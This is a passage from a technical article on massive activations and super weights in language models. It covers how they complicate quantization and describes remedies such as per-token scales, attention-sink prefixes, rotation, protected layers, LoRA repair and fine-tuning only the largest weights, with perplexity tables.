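Chance seems to partly determine which dimensions become massive. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compared three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed, and their three largest dimensions did not overlap. Quadrupling the weight decay roughly halves the peak value. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients were far too weak to maintain the large dimensions against weight decay, but the Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's update, which made the updates strong enough. This helps explain how large values persist in particular dimensions, but not why so few dimensions keep them.

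## Rounding, repairing and retraining models that have super weights

Developers often compress a language model before running it, and massive activations and super weights make this harder. The usual method is quantization, which stores each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

### Why one extreme value spoils the rounding

An 8-bit number can take 256 different values, or levels. The simplest scheme spaces these levels evenly between the smallest and largest values and rounds every number to the nearest level. The distance between levels is

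step = (max − min) / 255

After RMSNorm, the first token of LLaMA-2-7B has two large entries, about 55.1 and −32.5. If all tokens share one scale, the rounding step is 87.6/255, or about 0.34. Most entries of ordinary tokens lie between −2 and 2, a range that contains only about a dozen levels, so rounding erases most differences smaller than 0.34.

The inputs to the down-projections are even harder to round. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports values above 1,000 there in the second and second-to-last layers, the layers where LLaMA-2-7B writes and cancels its massive activations. A range of 1,000 gives a step of almost 4, so any hidden unit smaller than about 2 rounds to zero.

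Giving each token its own scale confines the coarse rounding to the spike tokens. An ordinary token with values between −4 and 4 then has a step of about 0.03. The first token still has a step of 0.34, but its other entries are only about 0.004, so rounding them to zero loses almost nothing.

*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) tested a similar change in image models. Quantizing activations with one scale for all tokens cut a DINOv2 model's accuracy from 83.3% to 19.2%, and scaling the outlier tokens separately raised it to 76.6%. A CLIP model's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 34.0% and recovered only to 55.8%, so outlier tokens were not the only source of error.

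Shared scales are still attractive because they are faster, especially if the developer fixes them in advance. In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B took 48.7 milliseconds to generate a token with fixed scales and 51.8 with a new scale for every token.

### Holding out the super activation

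Yu and colleagues proposed replacing the super activation with the median value, rounding the activations to 8 bits and converting them back, and then restoring the super activation's original value in 16 bits. This method needs no sample text, unlike SmoothQuant, an established alternative. SmoothQuant divides each dimension of the activations by a suitable factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which moves part of the activations' wide range into the weights.

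The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 with both weights and activations in 8 bits.

| Model | Unrounded | Plain rounding | Super activation held out | SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | not applicable |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | not reported |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | not reported |

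In Llama-7B, leaving one value out of the rounding gives three quarters of the improvement that SmoothQuant gives. Plain rounding does little harm to most of these models because Yu and colleagues already gave each token its own activation scale.

The remedy barely helps Mistral-7B or LLaMA-2-7B. Yu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's learned normalisation gains already shrink the super activation. In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the remaining error probably comes from the weights, since Yu and colleagues used a single scale for each weight matrix, and treating the activations can't correct that error. Son and colleagues used finer scales for the weights, again with one activation scale per token, and got a perplexity of 5.47, the same as the unrounded model.

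### Moving the massive values into a prefix

Son and colleagues keep massive activations out of the text altogether by putting a fixed prefix in front of it. They build the prefix in three steps:

1. Try every vocabulary entry as the next prefix token, and choose the one that leaves the least rounding error in a sample text of 512 tokens.
2. Keep that token if it at least halves the error, and look for another. Otherwise, stop.
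3. Fine-tune the prefix's keys and values to reduce both the prediction loss and the rounding error.

The model then reuses these stored keys and values for every text. The prefix takes over as the attention sink, and the tokens after it no longer develop massive activations. Late in LLaMA-2-7B, the largest activation among the text's tokens fell from 2,461 to 26, while the median hardly changed. Building the prefix for this model took about six hours on four GPUs.

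The next table gives WikiText-2 perplexity without and with the prefix, again with weights and activations in 8 bits.

| Activation scale | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per token | 5.47 → 5.37 | 6.22 → 6.15 | 5.30 → 5.21 |
| One for all tokens, computed for each input | 8.01 → 5.69 | 23.86 → 7.30 | 67.86 → 5.59 |
| One for all tokens, fixed in advance | 9,250 → 5.98 | 9,759 → 7.41 | 85.51 → 5.84 |
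| No rounding, no prefix | 5.47 | 6.13 | 5.25 |

The prefix makes shared scales usable. Without it, sharing a scale raises LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity by about 2.5 points, and fixing that scale in advance breaks the model, possibly because the fixed range is too narrow for some spikes and cuts them off. With a fixed scale and no prefix, the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an older model without a gated MLP, rises only from 10.86 to 11.45.

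Some of the improvement is unrelated to rounding. When rounded with one scale per token, LLaMA-2-7B with the prefix does better than the unrounded model, because the third step also trains the prefix to improve predictions. But on Llama 3 8B, the first two steps alone provided 91% of the accuracy gain, so most of the benefit there came from finding suitable tokens.

### Rotation and protected tokens

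Among current remedies, *G²PTQ* (2026) lists scaling, rotation, protecting a few important tokens, and gated attention, which has to be built in during training. Rotation spreads a large value over all dimensions. QuaRot, the best-known method of this kind, uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, each entry is 1/64 or −1/64. Rotating LLaMA-2-7B's first token would therefore turn its two large entries into 4,096 values of about ±1.37 or ±0.35:

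±55.1/64 ± 32.5/64 ≈ ±0.86 ± 0.51

The range shrinks from 87.6 to about 2.7, and a matching rotation of the weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

Rotation leaves some error at very low precision. Son and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.21 for Llama 3 8B with QuaRot at 4 bits, compared with 6.13 for the unrounded model. Adding their prefix reduced it to 7.41.

While generating text, models also store the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. Su and colleagues note that a few massive values can dominate shared scales there as well. IntactKV keeps the first few tokens' keys and values unrounded, while RotateKV chooses which tokens to protect by the size of their activations. Both methods make sense given how attention sinks work, since an error in a spike token's key can affect every later token that attends to it.

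### Protecting super weights

A large weight causes the same problem as a large activation. Developers usually limit the problem by dividing a matrix into small blocks, each with its own scale, but smaller blocks require storing more scales. When Yu and colleagues rounded Llama-7B's weights to 4 bits, enlarging the blocks from 8×8 to 64×64 lowered average accuracy from 69.6% to 66.2%.

"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" proposes clipping all unusually large weights, rounding the matrix, and then restoring only the super weight in 16 bits. Accuracy then falls more slowly as the blocks of weights that are rounded together get larger. The paper also reports that two earlier methods already protect super weights without identifying them. AWQ multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, and SqueezeLLM stores the most extreme 0.05% of weights in 16 bits, which always includes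 the super weights.

In *Float8@2bits*, Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026) left whole layers unrounded if they contained a super weight. Their method, EntQuant, rounds weights to 8-bit numbers, chooses the scales so that the same few values occur often, and gives common values short codes, so the average weight takes far fewer than 8 bits. NF4 and HQQ, two common methods, also need no sample text. All perplexities are for LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2, where the unrounded model scores 5.47.

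| Method | Approximate bits per weight | All layers rounded | Layers with super weights left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 4 | 5.65 | 5.59 |
| HQQ | 4 | 5.68 | 5.60 |
| HQQ | 3 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| HQQ | 2 | 7,500 | 1,200 |
| EntQuant with 8-bit integers | 4 | 22.10 | 5.56 |
| EntQuant with 8-bit integers | 3 | 5.99 | 5.87 |
| EntQuant with 8-bit floating-point numbers | 4 | 5.62 | 5.57 |

Leaving these layers unquantized improves results in every row, but HQQ at 2 bits still performs poorly. Some of the smaller gains may come from storing more weights at full precision.

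When EntQuant rounds every layer using 8-bit integers, it does much worse at 4 bits than at 3. Clipping is a likely cause. An 8-bit integer can't exceed 127 steps, and the 4-bit version uses smaller steps, so a super weight could fall outside the range and be cut to a much smaller value. The floating-point version covers a wider range, which would explain why it avoids the collapse.

Detecting the right layers also matters. The 4-bit integer version of LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 9.55. Excluding the layers found with the default detection threshold lowered it only to 7.82, while a stricter threshold, which excluded more layers, lowered it to 4.96.

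### Repairing a lost super weight

Fine-tuning can restore a super weight. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* reports that LoRA returned LLaMA-2-7B's super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value. The paper does not specify how the weight was removed.

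The paper also concludes that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient to restore the activations. This conclusion applies to compressed matrices, in which many other weights have also changed. If only one weight had been deleted, putting it back would restore the model exactly.

The evidence comes from the down-projection matrix of layer 2, which the team approximated by keeping only its strongest components (truncated SVD). Recovering the super weight took at least 1,500 of the 4,096 components. Recovering all the weights that the compression method HASSLE-free selects as critical took nearly all 4,096 components. HASSLE-free itself preserved 95% of the original activation magnitude. In layer 18, which has no known super weight, the important weights were just as hard to recover. The conclusion about activations is therefore inferred from how many components different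 weights need, not from measuring the effect of restoring the super weight alone.

The independent researcher who broke OLMo-1B by zeroing one super weight also repaired it by freezing the whole model and training a single vector of 8,192 numbers, which was added to the damaged row of the down-projection. The researcher trained the vector to match the original model's predictions. After 400 steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen from 2,884 to 25.2, which reverses about 93% of the damage on a logarithmic scale.

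This patch was nearly three times as long as the original row and pointed in a very different direction (cosine 0.13), so it did not simply restore the missing weight. The repair also depended on many small changes, since keeping only the patch's 16 largest entries made the repaired model much worse.

Both kinds of repair are possible because every entry in a row of the down-projection matrix writes to the same dimension, so many hidden units together can replace the contribution of one. OLMo-1B's other super weight is in the same row, which gives the patch another large hidden unit to use. The patch is a single experiment, and it leaves the model's perplexity 45% higher than the original's.

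### Training only the largest weights

Since a few weights matter so much, they might also be good ones to fine-tune. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B by training only the weights with the largest magnitudes and freezing the rest. The training data was 2,251 school science questions from ARC-Easy. Each question has about four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

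| What they trained | Number of trained parameters | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Largest weights | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Largest weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |
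| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |

When only the largest weights were trained, both models performed no better than chance. Training weights at random positions did not have this effect, so the failure was not due to training too few weights. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight's importance to a trained model does not make it a good weight to train on its own. With LoRA on the attention matrices, a model can learn the task without any change to its super weights.

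The random control was run only once. The gain from 60.65% to 64.18% could be partly luck, since LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.88% in one run but averaged 62.90% over ten others. The gap between 64% and 26% is much too large for luck to explain.

Subramanian and colleagues call all the weights they train super weights, but the published list has only two for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B. Even the smallest set they train therefore contains at least 96 weights that nobody has shown to be critical, and the larger sets contain thousands.

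The confirmed super weights may not be the main cause of the collapse. Training changed the selected weights by 8% on average and 31% at most, but Yu and colleagues had found that multiplying a super weight by up to 3 barely affected accuracy in four other models. In OLMo-7B, deleting two super weights left accuracy at 60.5%, far above the 26.3% after training the 100 largest weights.

The random control may also differ from the large weights in more than size, because all the random positions are in down-projections but only 52 of OLMo-1B's 100 largest weights are. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which large weights produce large activations, gradients and updates, but elsewhere in the paper they argue that the optimiser suppresses updates at these same positions. Training only OLMo-1B's two confirmed super weights, and in a separate run only large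 weights that are harmless to delete, would show which cause the failure.
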